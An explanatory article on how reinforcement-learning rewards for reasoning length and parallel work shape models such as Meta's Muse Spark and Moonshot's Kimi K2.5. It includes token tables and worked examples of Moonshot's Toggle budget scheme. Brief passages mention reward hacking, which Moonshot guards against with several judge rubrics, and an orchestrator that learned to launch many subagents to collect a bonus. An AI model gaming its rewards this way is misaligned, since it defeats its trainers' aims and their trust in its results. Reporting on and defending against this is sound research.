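Meta released Muse Spark, a reasoning model that can use tools, in April 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), the model's reinforcement learning maximises correctness subject to a penalty on thinking time. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then solved problems with far fewer tokens, and finally lengthened its solutions again and became more accurate. Meta calls the second stage thought compression and attributes it to the penalty.

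A constant penalty can produce the first two stages. The earlier theory implies that as a hard task gets easier for a model, the best reasoning length first rises, because each step achieves more and makes longer reasoning worthwhile, and then falls, because the model needs fewer steps to solve the task.

This calculation doesn't explain why the solutions grew again, because the best length for a single task keeps falling after its peak. Problems that were once too hard to be worth attempting may have become worthwhile and raised the average length. Meta could also have changed the penalty or the mix of problems during training, but it doesn't give the penalty rate or say whether it stayed constant. *Life After Llama*, another DeepLearning.AI article, notes that Meta also did not disclose the model's size, architecture or training data.

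Outside tests do find that Muse Spark uses few tokens. The blog monkfrom.earth quotes figures from Artificial Analysis for the total output on its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests:

| Model | Output tokens |
|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 58 million |
| GPT-5.4 | 120 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 157 million |

Muse Spark ranked fourth on the index, so its lower token use did not come from a general failure to answer. But these models differ in much more than their rewards, and the totals don't show whether Muse Spark used fewer tokens on easy questions or stopped too early on hard ones. Measuring how much of the difference the penalty explains would require a version of Muse Spark trained without it.

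### Token budgets at Moonshot

Moonshot ranked answers by length within each group when training its earlier Kimi k1.5. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a different approach. Moonshot had found that models trained under a rigid token budget often still cut their reasoning short when later given more tokens for a hard problem, which it calls length-overfitting.

Moonshot's remedy, Toggle, alternates between two training phases. In one, the model may write up to the maximum length and earns the ordinary reward. In the other, a correct answer earns nothing if it exceeds the problem's length budget, but the budget applies only when the model's success rate on that problem has reached a set threshold. Moonshot sets each budget once, at the start of training, from a chosen percentile of the lengths of correct answers.

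Suppose the threshold is 50% and the budget for a problem is 6,000 tokens. If six of eight rollouts are correct and three of those run over the budget, the three long ones earn zero in the budget phase, the same as wrong answers. If only three of the eight are correct, all three earn full reward at any length. The budget therefore doesn't affect hard problems until the model can solve them fairly reliably.

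Toggle's alternating phases may add little over training on the average of the two rewards unless each phase lasts long enough for the model to change noticeably. Moonshot subtracts the group mean from each reward but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the updates from two short phases add up to roughly what the averaged reward would produce. Under that average, a correct answer over the budget earns 0.5.

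Moonshot tested Toggle on an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking. Toggle reduced output by 25% to 30% on average with almost no effect on scores, and the model repeated fewer checks and mechanical calculations. Training on maths and programming also shortened answers to science and general-knowledge questions. This evidence is stronger than Cursor's or Meta's because it compares a model before and after a specific kind of training. But Moonshot does not report a matching run with a rigid budget, so the test is better evidence that Toggle saves tokens than that alternating prevents length-overfitting.

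The finished Kimi K2.5 still writes more than some of its rivals. The table gives scores, with average output in thousands of tokens in brackets:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 96.1% (25) | 94.5% (30) | 95.0% (15) | 93.1% (16) |
| LiveCodeBench | 85.0% (18) | 82.6% (25) | 87.4% (13) | 83.3% (16) |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.6% (14) | 84.5% (13) | 91.9% (8) | 82.4% (7) |

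Across the seven tests in Moonshot's comparison, Kimi K2.5 averaged 24,000 tokens, 16% fewer than Kimi K2 Thinking but 71% more than Gemini 3 Pro. A model trained to a token budget can therefore still use more tokens than its competitors, and a low token count is not evidence that a model was trained with a length penalty.

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 after its reinforcement learning, which included the budget reward. If Cursor trained Composer 2 from that released model, some of Composer 2's efficient behaviour may have come from Moonshot's training and persisted through Cursor's.

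For open-ended tasks, *Kimi K2.5* describes judges that score qualities such as helpfulness, an appropriate level of detail and strict instruction following. Moonshot uses several alternative rubrics to make reward hacking harder. Moonshot does not report how heavily it weights instruction following relative to the other qualities, or how the judges' scores compare in size with the rewards for correct answers.

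### Rewards for parallel work

Kimi K2.5 can also act as an orchestrator, which splits a task among several subagents that work at the same time. Moonshot trains only the orchestrator, with the reward

R = λ₁ · (starting subagents) + λ₂ · (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the result)

The two λ's here are weights on bonuses, not penalty rates. Moonshot rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents because it otherwise tends to do everything itself and never learns what parallel work could achieve. On its own, this bonus encouraged the orchestrator to start many subagents without dividing the task sensibly, so Moonshot also rewards finished subtasks. Both weights fall to zero during training, which leaves only the reward for the quality of the result. Phasing out these bonuses is the reverse of adding a length penalty late, but both schedules give a model time to discover a useful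 behaviour before that behaviour has to be justified by better results.

Moonshot limits this work by the number of critical steps, which approximates elapsed time. For each stage, it adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage counts as 31 critical steps, although the total is 53. Splitting the 30-step job in half between two subagents lowers the count to 16 but leaves the total at 53.

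Counting only critical steps again leaves some work unpenalized. Ten more subagents that each took 15 steps would add 150 steps to the total but nothing to the critical steps. That may suit a user who is waiting for an answer, but not one who pays per token. Moonshot reports that, compared with a single agent, parallel agents cut latency on broad web searches by a factor of up to 4.5 and raised a combined measure of accuracy and completeness from 72.8% to 79.0%. These results show the value of parallel work, not the effect of either bonus.

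### Adjustable effort

Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026), a report on a later and larger model, describes reinforcement learning at several levels of reasoning effort. According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three effort levels and three kinds of task (general, agentic and coding), and then trained a single model to imitate all nine. With separate teachers, a developer can set a different trade-off between correctness and length for each effort level, instead of looking for one that suits every task and user.
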